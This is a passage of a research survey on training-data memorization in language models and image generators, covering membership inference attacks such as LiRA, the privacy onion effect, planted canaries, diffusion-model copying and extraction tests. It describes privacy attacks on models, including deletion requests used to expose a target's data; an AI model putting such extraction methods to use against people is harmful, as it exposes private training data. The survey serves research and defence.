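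At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and 27.6% in CIFAR-100. It identified 1.4% of the training sentences for a small GPT-2 model trained for 20 passes over Wikipedia text. The simple loss attack identified almost none in any of the three datasets.

An earlier attack by Yunhui Long and colleagues gives more direct evidence that atypical examples are the easiest to identify. It selects the 10% of pictures whose internal representations in the network are farthest from their nearest neighbour, and gives no confident predictions for the rest. Its average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 53.5%, but it identified 2.2% of the training pictures at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, more than most of the other earlier attacks that Carlini and colleagues tested.

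Atypical examples aren't always easy to recognise as training data, however. Some pictures have a high loss when left out of training and still have a fairly high loss after the network trains on them. LiRA works best when the two bell curves are far apart, which requires a picture whose high loss falls sharply once the network trains on it. Zhang and colleagues' hardest documents scored low for the same reason.

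*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's success is closely related to how much higher a model's loss is on new data than on its training data. But this gap doesn't fully predict the risk to the most exposed examples. In the 2021 experiments, a CIFAR-10 network was easier to attack at low false-positive rates than an ImageNet network, even though the CIFAR-10 network did much better on new pictures.

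### The privacy onion effect

If most of the risk falls on a few atypical examples, an obvious remedy is to remove them and train again. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues tried this with image classifiers in *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022). They trained 200,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures and recorded how often LiRA correctly classified each picture as included or left out. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed pictures, which were generally atypical and sometimes mislabelled, and repeated the experiment with the rest.

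| Pictures under attack | Training pictures found at a false-positive rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 1.5% |
| The other 45,000, before the removal | 0.1% |
| The same 45,000, after the removal and retraining | 0.6% |

The attack then found six times as many of the remaining pictures as it would have if they had stayed about as safe as before. Removing one layer of exposed examples had exposed another, hence the comparison with an onion.

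The researchers ruled out several other explanations. Two separate sets of 100,000 networks produced nearly the same list of the 5,000 most exposed pictures, with 4,974 in common, so the scores weren't just noise. Removing 5,000 random pictures, or the 5,000 safest ones, left the attack about as effective as before, so the smaller dataset wasn't the cause. To test whether the removed pictures had been using up the networks' limited capacity to memorize, the researchers replaced them with 5,000 randomly labeled pictures from CIFAR-100. These were extremely atypical, but adding them had very little effect on how exposed the other pictures were.

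The removed pictures had made others that resembled them harder to identify as training data. For ten of the newly exposed pictures, removing all 5,000 raised LiRA's average advantage from 0.42 to 0.80, where 0 means random guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy. Removing only 25 pictures, chosen separately for each target, produced more than half of that increase. The same procedure raised the advantage for ten randomly chosen pictures only from 0.34 to 0.42. This fits Feldman's theory, in which an example becomes a singleton if the few others in its subpopulation are removed, so whether it is atypical depends on the rest of the dataset.

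Duplicates protect each other in the same way. Removing one or two copies raised the attacker's advantage by 0.42 on average for the five pictures whose exposure increased most. But adding a second copy of a record isn't a way to protect it. The networks in the experiment trained on random samples, so one copy could be present without the other. If both copies are always included or left out together, the attacker has to distinguish two copies from none, which is easier than distinguishing one from none. So even when a single copy has a low score, the attacker may still be able to tell whether its content was in the training data.

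Because of this effect, deleting one person's data from a model at their request may make someone with similar data easier to identify. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this by requesting the deletion of examples similar to a target's. Later deletions can also expose examples that passed a privacy test, so the test's results apply only to the exact dataset it used. The researchers demonstrated the effect only on small image classifiers, so its size in language models is unknown.

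### Language models that see each text once

LiRA needs many shadow models, and training even one large language model is expensive, so researchers tested language models with attacks that don't use shadow models. These often did little better than guessing, and it was unclear whether the attacks were too weak or the models leaked little about their training data. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained each model on a random half of a set of web documents from C4, and the largest set had about 100 million documents.

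The researchers used 128 shadow models in most of their attacks and compared losses instead of label probabilities. They reported the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that an attack scores a randomly chosen training text higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The models in the table were trained for one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation.

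| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

Even this strong attack never reached 0.7. The researchers had expected similar results for all model sizes, since they increased the training data in proportion to model size, and they couldn't fully explain the uneven pattern. When they instead trained every model on about 8.3 million documents, larger models were consistently easier to attack.

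Repeated passes over the same data made a much larger difference. When a 140-million-parameter model was trained repeatedly on about 524,000 documents, the AUC was 0.604 after one pass, 0.864 after two, 0.944 after three and almost perfect after 13. In earlier work, Zhang and colleagues trained their models for 60 passes. The high scores from those models show which documents are easiest to memorize, but they overstate how much a single pass would reveal.

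Hayes and colleagues studied a 140-million-parameter model trained for one pass over its data. They compared the 1,000 training texts that LiRA was most likely to identify correctly with the 1,000 it was least likely to identify. The most identifiable texts tended to be longer and to have more distinctive words, as measured by TF-IDF. They were also more likely to contain tokens that the model's vocabulary didn't cover.

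In the basic form of TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a word's score is the number of times it occurs in a document multiplied by log(N/m), where N is the number of documents and m is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs three times in a document scores 3 × log(100,000), or about 35, if only 10 out of a million documents contain it, but 3 × log(2), or about 2, if half of them do. Hayes and colleagues averaged the unnormalized scores over all the tokens in each text, so longer texts may have scored higher partly because they repeat words more often.

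Texts that came late in training were also more exposed, probably because later training partly overwrites what a model stores about earlier texts. The order of the data is usually random, so atypicality can explain only part of the difference between texts. Chance also played a large role. In a test with 64 target models, LiRA correctly identified the average training text in 54% of the models that had trained on it. The result for a single text often differed between models of the same design.

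### Canaries that are easy to detect or to reconstruct

Studies of natural text can't separate atypicality from length, topic and position in the training data. Researchers can control these properties by planting canaries. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, compared several kinds of canary to see which a model leaks most. They fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on the Enron emails. For each kind of canary, they planted 3,000 in the emails and held out another 3,000 for comparison.

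The researchers had Gemma write their canaries, which were fictional emails from an energy company around the year 2000. They varied the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities of possible tokens more equal as it rises, so unlikely tokens appear more often. At a temperature of 0.8, one canary was a plausible message about a delayed propane delivery. At 3, the canaries looked much like random tokens, although each token still depended on the ones before it.

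Mitchell and colleagues used two tests to compare these canaries with random tokens, real emails, repeated pairs of uncommon tokens and other designs. The detection test measured how much the additional training had raised the probability of a canary. In the reconstruction test, they gave the model the first 50 tokens of a canary and checked how closely the next 10 tokens it produced matched the original. They then subtracted the number of successes on canaries the model had never seen.

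High-temperature canaries were the easiest to detect, while those with temperatures between 0.8 and 1.5 were the easiest to reconstruct. As a hypothetical example, suppose training raises the probability of each token from 40% to 80% in an ordinary canary, and from 0.1% to 10% in a strange one. The strange canary is easier to detect because each token's probability has risen by a factor of 100 instead of 2. But the ordinary one is easier to reconstruct because each correct token is now the most probable, whereas in the strange canary a wrong token could easily remain more probable than the right one.

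Canaries can also be too strange to detect reliably. Random tokens were harder to detect than high-temperature text unless each canary occurred 30 times. The researchers then trained a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma further on ten copies of each canary, varying how many parameters the model could adjust. With the fewest adjustable parameters, canaries generated at a temperature of 0.8 or 1 were the easiest to detect, and the most detectable temperature rose as the number of adjustable parameters increased. When the model could adjust all of its parameters, it memorized even the random tokens well enough for the test to detect them perfectly. The level of atypicality that is easiest to detect therefore depends on how much the model can store.

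The choice of canary can decide whether a model looks safe. In one experiment, the researchers trained with very weak differential privacy and planted one copy of each canary. They counted leakage as concerning if an attack could find 75% of the planted canaries while wrongly flagging 25% of those not planted. Only the canaries that Gemma wrote passed this threshold, so a test with any of the older designs would have missed this leakage. All of these results come from additional training on a narrow set of emails, and memorization may differ in the original training on general text.

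### Rare words and the loss in *Memory Dial*

*Memory Dial* (Zhang and Emami, 2026) reports that rare sequences are harder to memorize than frequent ones, which seems to contradict the link between atypicality and memorization. The method adds a second loss to ordinary training. This loss first divides the model's token scores by a temperature of 0.1, which exaggerates the differences between them and puts more pressure on the model to memorize. A setting called α controls the second loss's share of the total, from 0 (ordinary training) to 1.

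The researchers divided training sequences into three equal groups. For each sequence, they gave GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) the first 32 tokens and measured its loss on the next 16.

| Group | Loss with α = 0 | Loss with α = 0.8 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High frequency | 32.40 | 27.21 | 5.19 |
| Middle frequency | 31.89 | 26.58 | 5.31 |
| Rare | 36.76 | 29.69 | 7.07 |

Zhang and Emami sorted the sequences by the average frequency of their tokens, not by the number of copies, so their "rare" group contains text with uncommon words. This is closer to what this report calls atypical. The higher loss on this group doesn't show that the model memorized these sequences less, because uncommon words are harder to predict whether or not a model has trained on the sequence, and the experiment didn't compare the results with similar text that the model had never seen.

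The other figures don't show a simple effect of frequency either. The middle group had the lowest loss, and the rare group improved the most when training pushed the model to memorize. That improvement compares two ways of training, so it doesn't measure counterfactual memorization, but it gives no sign that text with uncommon words is harder to memorize. A separate test did use sequences that occur exactly once. Their loss fell from 3.42 to 2.94 as α rose from 0 to 0.6, but the test had no repeated sequences for comparison. The training was also short, at 449 steps.

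The result does support the claim that text with uncommon words is harder to recall, because its continuation starts from a lower probability. This agrees with the reconstruction test on Gemma, where the strangest canaries weren't the easiest to complete.

### Recognition without reproduction

Hayes and colleagues tested whether a model also reproduces the texts that LiRA identifies as training data. They took the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for their 140-million-parameter model. Of these, 713 had been in the training data, compared with about 500 expected by chance. The researchers then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and computed the probability that it would generate the next 50.

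The easiest of the 713 training texts to extract had only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being generated per attempt, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of producing it. A 1 in 100,000 chance corresponds to an average probability of about 79% per token, which a predictable text could reach without being memorized. The researchers found no correlation between how easily LiRA identified a text as training data and how easily the model reproduced it. But a small model reproduces very little of its training data after a single pass, so this experiment could have missed a relationship that appears in larger models.

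Deduplication also affects the two risks differently. It sharply reduced copying in Lee and colleagues' experiments, but when Hayes and colleagues removed duplicates from C4 with a similar method, LiRA's AUC barely changed, from 0.683 to 0.680. This evidence is limited because the procedure removed only about 4% of the documents and the AUC is an average over all texts, but the result is what one would expect if most of the texts that LiRA recognizes have no duplicates.

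Atypicality therefore helps predict whether someone can tell that a text was in the training data, as long as the model can learn the text at all. For the model to output the text word for word, it usually also has to be trained on it repeatedly, either through several copies or, as with the canaries planted once in 2018, through several passes over one copy.

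## 2022 to 2026: Which pictures image generators reproduce

Duplication and atypicality affect image generators much as they affect language models. Generators mostly reproduce pictures that have many copies in the training data, while unusual pictures are the easiest to recognise as training data. A specific caption can also lead a generator to one training picture, much as a long prompt can lead a language model to one passage. One large generator reproduced three unusual pictures that each occurred only once in its training data, but there is little other evidence of this kind.

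### Deciding what counts as a copy

Nasr and colleagues, who count copies by pixel distance instead of exact matches, measured the typical difference between corresponding pixel values:

distance(a, b) = √(Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d)

Here *d* is the number of values in each picture, and the distance runs from 0 to 1. A generated picture counted as a copy if it was within 0.15 of a training picture. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. Stable Diffusion, a generator that anyone can download, produced a recognisable portrait of Barack Obama, but the portrait didn't count as a copy because the nearest training pictures were more than 0.3 away.

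A fixed distance threshold gives false matches for small, plain pictures. A generated blue sky can be within 0.05 of a CIFAR-10 training picture because the dataset has many blue skies. For CIFAR-10, Nasr and colleagues therefore counted a generated picture as a copy only if its distance to the nearest training picture was unusually small compared with its average distance to the 50 nearest.

Pixel distance also misses an object that reappears against a new background. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues set out to count such cases. They compared ten networks that convert a picture into a list of numbers describing its content, and relied mostly on SSCD, a network trained to recognise edited copies of a picture. They found a significant amount of visible copying above an SSCD similarity of 0.5. The measure gives some false alarms, especially for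 pictures with simple textures.

Image generators sometimes reproduce only part of a training picture. *From Modes to Memories* (López Amado, Fumero and Locatello, 2026) shows an example in which Stable Diffusion, given the same caption, generated the same room every time but varied the pattern on the curtains. Researchers call this template copying, and a measure that compares whole pictures can easily miss it.

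### Copies from Stable Diffusion and Imagen

Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a public collection of billions of captioned web pictures. In 2022, Somepalli and colleagues gave it 9,000 captions from a subset of 12 million LAION pictures and compared the results with that subset. About 170 of the generated pictures, or 1.88%, had a similarity above 0.5 to a picture in the subset. This probably understates the copying, since the subset was less than 0.6% of the training data.

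The training pictures behind these close matches had 34.1 copies each on average, compared with 11.6 for a random picture from the subset. None of the 9,000 generated pictures matched the picture whose caption was used as the prompt, so whenever Stable Diffusion copied a picture, it was a different one. For example, adding the phrase "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced one particular sofa from LAION about 20% of the time.

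Nasr and colleagues expected to find the most copies among pictures that were duplicated in the training data. They took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. Different random starting points normally lead to different pictures, so the researchers flagged a caption when at least 10 of its 500 pictures were nearly identical. They then compared the flagged pictures with the training data and found 94 copies. They found about a dozen more by checking the top 1,000 candidates by eye.

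The search found only about one copy for every 3,700 captions, even among the most-duplicated pictures. Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates, but the search had selected for duplication, so this doesn't show that a picture needs that many to be copied. Of the copied pictures, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person.

The researchers repeated the search on Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, compared with Stable Diffusion's 890 million. Imagen reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most-duplicated pictures in its training data. Nasr and colleagues conclude that Imagen memorizes more than Stable Diffusion. But the two models' rates aren't directly comparable, because the Stable Diffusion search went much further down the list of most-duplicated pictures.

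López Amado and colleagues provide more direct evidence that duplication causes copying. They trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 with between 2 and 800 copies of each of 64 chosen pictures. The copies made up about a fifth of the training data, but a third of the 50,000 generated pictures (16,605) reproduced one of the 64. Kandpal and colleagues had found a similarly disproportionate effect in text.

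Removing duplicates has had mixed results. When Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and retrained, the number of training pictures that turned up among about a million generated ones fell by 23%, from 1,280 to 986. Deduplicating text had reduced copying at least sixfold. CIFAR-10 is small, and the researchers expected a larger effect on web collections, where they saw a stronger link between duplication and extraction.

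People also adapt Stable Diffusion to a new style or character by training a small add-on, called a LoRA, on a few pictures. In *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the SSCD similarity score to measure how closely the output of such models resembled their training pictures. Deduplication lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.53 for a set of celebrity portraits, but only from 0.76 to 0.65 for a set of Pokémon pictures.

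### Specific captions

Duplicated pictures often have duplicated captions too. To separate the effects of the two, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023) examines about 50 pictures with at least 250 near-duplicates each in LAION. Stable Diffusion v1.4 reproduced some of them, but only those whose copies also had similar captions.

They then trained Stable Diffusion v2.1 further on 10,000 LAION pictures. In some versions, duplicated pictures appeared five times as often as the rest. The scores below give the similarity that the closest 5% of generated pictures exceeded, so a lower score means less copying.

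| Training data | Similarity |
|---|---|
| No duplicates, one caption per picture | 0.638 |
| Duplicated pictures with the same caption each time | 0.663 |
| Duplicated pictures with varying captions | 0.576 |
| No duplicates, about 20 captions per picture | 0.420 |

Varying the captions reduced copying by more than duplication increased it. But the model passed over the data about 160 times, so it had many chances to memorize even a picture without duplicates. Varying captions may have a different effect in a single pass over billions of pictures.

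In another test, the researchers varied how specific the captions were. Copying was lowest when every picture had the caption "An image" and highest when each had its own description. Captions of random words led to an amount of copying in between, so a caption retrieves a picture best when it is both distinctive and related to the content. *Mitigate Replication and Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) made captions more general, and its replication score fell from 0.662 to 0.449 with almost no change in picture quality.

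Ordinary users also get copies occasionally. The 2023 study gave Stable Diffusion v2.1 100,000 prompts that people had written and compared the resulting images with about 400 million training pictures. About 1.2% of the images had a similarity score above 0.5, even though this version was trained on at least partly deduplicated data. Some of these matches were false alarms.

The study also found that pictures copied without being duplicated in the training data tended to be simple, with little variation in brightness and small file sizes. Brightness variation and file size each had a correlation of about −0.3 with similarity. This would match the finding that language models easily complete repetitive text. But simple textures also cause false alarms in SSCD, so some of the correlation may come from SSCD itself.

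### Why a perfect denoiser would only copy

A diffusion model learns to recover a clean picture from a noisy one. For a finite training set, the best possible solution has an exact formula, which López Amado and colleagues write as:

D(x) = Σ wᵢ(x) xᵢ,  where wᵢ(x) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Here *x* is the noisy picture, the xᵢ are the training pictures, σ is the amount of noise, and ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the distance between the noisy picture and a training picture. The ideal denoiser returns a weighted average of the training pictures, with the largest weights on those nearest to the input. Several training pictures could have produced the same noisy input, and this average is the guess with the smallest expected squared error.

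Suppose a dataset has three one-pixel pictures with brightness A = 0, B = 2 and C = 10. A and B are similar, and C is atypical. The table shows how the ideal denoiser processes a noisy value of 1.5.

| Noise σ | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 3.34 |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.00 |

With a lot of noise, the output is a blend of all three pictures. As the noise decreases, the nearest picture makes up more of the blend, and at σ = 0.3 the output is B. Generation starts with heavy noise and ends with almost none, so the ideal model always produces a training picture.

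Each copy of a picture adds another term to the average in the formula. If the dataset contains C eight times, the ideal model generates C in eight cases out of ten, instead of one in three. This probability depends on C's share of the data, so duplicating every picture a thousand times would not change it.

A caption similarly changes the weight of each training picture before the noisy input affects it, as if adding copies of the pictures that fit the caption. If a caption fits only C, the ideal model returns C every time, even if C occurs only once in the training data. This helps explain why specific captions and duplicates both lead to copying.

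### What keeps trained models from copying

Real generators produce new pictures, so they must fall short of the ideal solution. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found that training usually ends before copying begins. They trained models on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. A model with 4 million parameters needed about 100,000 training steps to produce good pictures, regardless of how many photographs it had, and began to copy after about 300 steps per photograph.

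Copying would therefore start at about 300,000 steps with 1,000 photographs, well after the generated pictures became good, and at about 3 million steps with 10,000. Below roughly 330 photographs, copying would start before the pictures were good, so stopping early enough to prevent it would leave the pictures poor. That is a concern for small specialist collections, such as medical scans.

A larger dataset also means that a model trains on each photograph less often in a given number of steps, which could have explained the delay. But when the researchers used every photograph in every step, so that the models trained on each one equally often, those with more photographs still began to copy later. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to networks learning smooth functions first, because the ideal solution at low noise changes abruptly between one training picture and the next.

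*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) independently found that a larger training set delays memorization. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reports that a large learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the parameters bigger, prevents memorization.

Limited capacity can also prevent copying. If the dataset is large enough relative to the network, the network can't represent the ideal solution and won't copy however long it trains. In the face experiment, networks with more parameters learned to make good pictures sooner but also began to copy sooner.

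As the training set grows, image generators shift gradually from copying pictures to making new ones. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, trained models on increasingly large parts of several datasets. At an intermediate stage, the models repeatedly generated certain pictures that weren't in the training data but were apparently blends of several that were. For photographs of churches, these pictures were most common with about 4,900 training pictures. Larger models needed more data to reach each stage.

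These results explain why an average picture in a large collection is safe. A picture with hundreds of copies can still be memorized, because the model trains on it hundreds of times as often as on the rest. Somepalli and colleagues had similarly proposed in 2022 that Stable Diffusion trained long enough to overfit part of its data.

### How a prompt leads to a copy

Most text-to-image generators use classifier-free guidance. At every step, they predict the finished picture twice, once with the prompt and once without it, then multiply the difference by a factor *g*, often about 7, to make the result fit the prompt better. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, worked out how this guidance contributes to copying in a model that makes the best possible predictions.

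At the first step, the input is pure noise. If the model has memorized a caption together with its picture, the prediction with the prompt can already be close to that training picture, x*. The prediction without the prompt has nothing to go on, so it is close to μ, the average of all training pictures. The combined prediction is then approximately:

μ + g(x* − μ)

If a point's average brightness is 0.50 and its brightness in the training picture is 0.55, the combined prediction is 0.85. Guidance therefore exaggerates the differences between the memorized picture and the average one. In practice, these models work on a compressed version of the picture instead of its pixels.

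The exaggerated prediction helps determine the partly denoised picture used in the next step. Both predictions start from that picture, so even the one made without the prompt can now move towards the training picture. At the last step, the remaining error is the error of the prediction with the prompt plus *g* − 1 times the difference between the two predictions. With *g* = 7, a difference of 0.01 adds 0.06 to the error. A close copy is therefore assured only if both predictions have reached the same training picture.

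Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, traced copying in Stable Diffusion v1.4 to how it encodes prompts. The model uses CLIP, which represents pictures and text as lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture and its caption are close together. CLIP turns a prompt into 77 embeddings, one per token position. Only the embedding at the end-of-text marker is trained to represent the whole prompt. Stable Diffusion v1.4 fills unused positions by repeating this marker, so a short prompt produces many near-copies of that embedding. All previously reported memorized prompts had fewer than 40 tokens, which left more than 30 near-copies in each.

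Kim and No tested 458 prompts that reliably reproduced a training picture. When they blanked out the embeddings of the words, the new pictures still had an average similarity of 0.42 to the originals. When they kept the words and blanked out the end marker and the padding, similarity fell to 0.04, but the pictures also became incoherent. Filling the unused positions with exclamation marks and blanking out the one remaining end marker prevented most copying while keeping the pictures coherent.

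Kim and No report that exact copying largely disappeared in Stable Diffusion v2.1, which doesn't repeat the end marker as padding. But v2.1 was also trained on deduplicated data, so comparing the versions can't show how much of the improvement came from the padding. The experiments within v1.4 are better evidence because they changed only the embeddings.

Copying can also be reduced without making the model ignore the prompt. In *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026) reduced the influence of the padding and spread the model's attention more evenly over neighbouring words. They could then double the weight of the words themselves, which made the pictures fit the prompt better without bringing them closer to the training pictures. A specific caption therefore seems to cause copying because it is linked to one picture, not because it is detailed.

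### Whether good pictures require memorization

Nasr and colleagues suspected that diffusion models might be good partly because they memorize. As their CIFAR-10 models improved during training, the share of training pictures that a membership inference attack identified rose from 7% to nearly all, at a false-positive rate of 1%. They suggested that Feldman's theory, in which accurate classifiers have to memorize singletons, might extend to generators. But quality and training time increased together, so this test can't show that quality depends on memorization. In the face experiment, good pictures appeared before any copying.

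Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, adapted Feldman's argument to diffusion models and concluded that memorization is essential only at low noise levels. His argument depends on a long tail of subpopulations that a learner can't treat alike. Heavy noise removes most of the differences between them, so a rare bird and a common one may look the same, and a model can use one prediction for both. Under light noise, the details that distinguish the rare bird are visible, and memorizing them can help.

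The early, high-noise steps determine a picture's overall structure, and the later steps add fine detail. This suggested a way to train a model that memorizes details but not whole pictures:

1. Choose a noise level and make one noisy version of each training picture at that level.
2. For all higher noise levels, train the model only on these noisy versions.
3. For lower noise levels, train it on the clean pictures as usual.

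The researchers add noise to each picture only once. If they added fresh noise on every pass, the model could average it out and recover the clean picture. A single noisy version doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the original, even if the model memorizes it perfectly. An adjusted loss function still lets the model learn to predict clean pictures from the noisy ones.

Shah and colleagues tested the new method on as few as 300 photographs of faces, where ordinary diffusion models copy heavily. An ordinary model gave sharp predictions even for extremely noisy inputs, which suggests that it was recalling particular faces. A model trained with the new method gave blurry predictions, as a model trained on far more data would. Over a wide range of noise levels, the new method combined picture quality and originality better than ordinary training did.

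Much of the copying in ordinary models is therefore unnecessary for image quality, at least with small datasets. The method doesn't eliminate memorization, since the model still learns fine detail from clean pictures. Shah and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that combining the two kinds of training prevents copies.

### Unusual pictures

Membership inference gives the clearest evidence that atypical pictures have a detectable effect on image generators. Nasr and colleagues applied LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack, to diffusion models trained on half of CIFAR-10. An improved version identified 44% of the training pictures at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The pictures that were easiest to identify looked very different from the rest of the dataset, while the hardest were all duplicates. As in classifiers, each copy makes the others harder to identify.

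To find out whether a generator would also reproduce atypical pictures, the researchers ranked Imagen's training pictures by the average distance between each picture's CLIP embedding and its 1,000 nearest neighbors. They tried to extract the 500 most isolated pictures and succeeded with three, all of which were unique in the training data.

The same method failed on all 10,000 of the most isolated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data. Nasr and colleagues think the difference arose because Imagen is larger and was trained longer on less data. This is plausible, but they didn't vary these factors separately.

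The Imagen result shows that a large generator can reproduce a picture that appeared only once in its training data. It is weaker evidence that being unusual makes reproduction more likely, because the researchers compared the outliers only with heavily duplicated pictures, not with ordinary pictures that also appeared once. Imagen's training data is also private, so they couldn't publish the three pictures.

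López Amado and colleagues ran a more controlled test in 2026. They trained two models on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures plus planted pictures from four sources: CIFAR-10 itself, unrelated classes from CIFAR-100, photographs of house numbers, and coloured handwritten digits, which were the most atypical. Each planted picture was in only one model's training data, in between 1 and 32 copies.

The researchers first looked for the planted pictures among 100,000 generated by each model. Pictures from all four sources began to appear only at about eight copies, and being atypical didn't lower the number needed. The sample was large enough to find pictures with a single copy, since a model that generated its training pictures in proportion to their copies would have produced each of them about nine times.

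They also tested whether the models had stored pictures they didn't generate. They started from a picture and repeatedly applied the denoiser to its own output at a fixed noise level. If the result stays close to the picture, the model retains it at that level. In the three-picture example with a noise level of 2, starting from A or B leads to a blend of the two at about 1, but starting from C leads back to C because no similar picture is close enough to change the result.

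The highest noise level at which an ideal model retains a picture is its critical scale. For a picture that makes up a small share θ of the data and is at distance *d* from everything else, this is approximately:

critical scale ≈ d / √(2 log(1/θ))

The critical scale is proportional to the distance *d* but depends much less on the number of copies. Doubling a picture's share from 1 to 2 in 10,000 raises the critical scale only from 0.233*d* to 0.242*d*, or about 4%. An isolated picture can therefore have a high critical scale with a single copy, even though the model would rarely generate it.

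The trained models followed this pattern. The researchers flagged a planted picture if its critical scale was higher than that of 95% of the pictures left out of training from the same source, which corrects for how unusual the source is. Among planted pictures that never appeared in the generated samples, the test flagged 88.2% of the coloured digits, 48.6% of the house numbers and 22% to 26% of the pictures from the two CIFAR datasets. For the digits, one copy was enough. But the models were small, and each was trained on only six planted pictures per source at each number of copies.

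This test requires the picture itself, so like membership inference it can confirm a suspicion but can't reveal a picture that nobody has. The models tested also didn't use captions. Nasr and colleagues had given Imagen the caption of each picture, and a caption that fits only one picture can lead a model to reproduce it even without many copies in the training data. That may be why Imagen reproduced three pictures that appeared only once in its training data, while the smaller models reproduced none. Kim and No note that nobody has systematically tested newer generators, such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, for memorization, so it isn't known whether they reproduce such pictures more often.

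## 2023 to 2026: What a count of exact copies leaves out

The number of exact copies of a passage predicts fairly well, on average, whether a language model will reproduce it, but other factors matter too. A model can complete some passages without having memorized them. Near-duplicates strengthen its memory of a passage without adding to the count. The same number of copies has less effect in a large collection than in a small one, and less effect early in training than late. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers measured these effects and found that earlier counts had missed many near-duplicates and that larger models reproduce more of the text that has few exact copies.

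### Recited, reconstructed and recollected text

Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted the text that language models reproduce into three categories. They studied Pythia, a family of models with public training data, and used a list of all the training sequences for which each model, given 32 tokens, produced exactly the next 32.

- **Recited** text has at least six copies in the training data. Much of it is web boilerplate, software licences and religious texts.
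- **Reconstructed** text repeats itself or counts upwards, like "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3". A model can continue it without ever having seen it.
- **Recollected** text is everything else, so it has few copies and no simple pattern.

The researchers chose six copies as the dividing line because perplexity behaves differently on each side of it. Low perplexity is a good sign that the model will reproduce a sequence with few copies, but for sequences with many copies, perplexity is almost the same whether or not the model reproduces them. Six is therefore a convenient place to divide these data, but memorization doesn't suddenly begin there.

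Most of the text each model reproduced was recited, but the recollected share grew from 4.49% in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, to 11.34% in the largest, with 12 billion. Larger models also reproduced more text overall, so the amount of recollected text grew even faster than its share. The amount of reconstructed text barely changed, presumably because even a small model can learn simple patterns such as counting.

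Recollected text isn't necessarily atypical. Much of it was legal or religious text, which usually exists in many slightly different versions. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that the models had memorized the small differences between versions, such as those between two translations of the same verse.

They also trained a statistical model to predict which sequences Pythia would reproduce. Among sequences with few copies, those without rare tokens were more likely to be reproduced. Distinctive words therefore seem to make a text less likely to be reproduced, although they make it easier to recognise as training data. An unpredictable opening made reproduction more likely, except in reconstructed text. An unusual opening may appear with only one continuation in the training data, so it leads the model to that continuation, much as a specific caption can lead an image generator to one picture.

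Beyond five copies, additional copies hardly affected the statistical model's prediction. That model also used Pythia's perplexity on the continuation. More copies lower this perplexity, so it may already have captured most of their effect. This could reconcile the result with the earlier finding that recall rises steadily up to about 900 copies.

### Comparing training text with unseen text

The rules for reconstructed text cover only two kinds of pattern, and a capable model can also guess many ordinary phrases. In their 2026 study of extraction, Cooper and colleagues used matched comparisons to measure how much of a model's success comes from guessing. They tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, in four steps:

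1. Choose passages from the training data and similar passages that the model never saw. The researchers took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated from January 2021 to December 2023, when the training data ended, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024.
2. Give the model the 50 tokens before each ending and compute the probability that it would generate the real ending.
3. Decide how often the test may wrongly flag an unseen passage, and set the threshold accordingly. With 5,000 unseen passages and a limit of 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest probability among them.
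4. Count a training passage as memorized only if its probability is above the threshold.

The researchers also ran the standard test, in which greedy decoding either reproduces the ending or doesn't.

| Length of ending | Rate for training passages | Rate for unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

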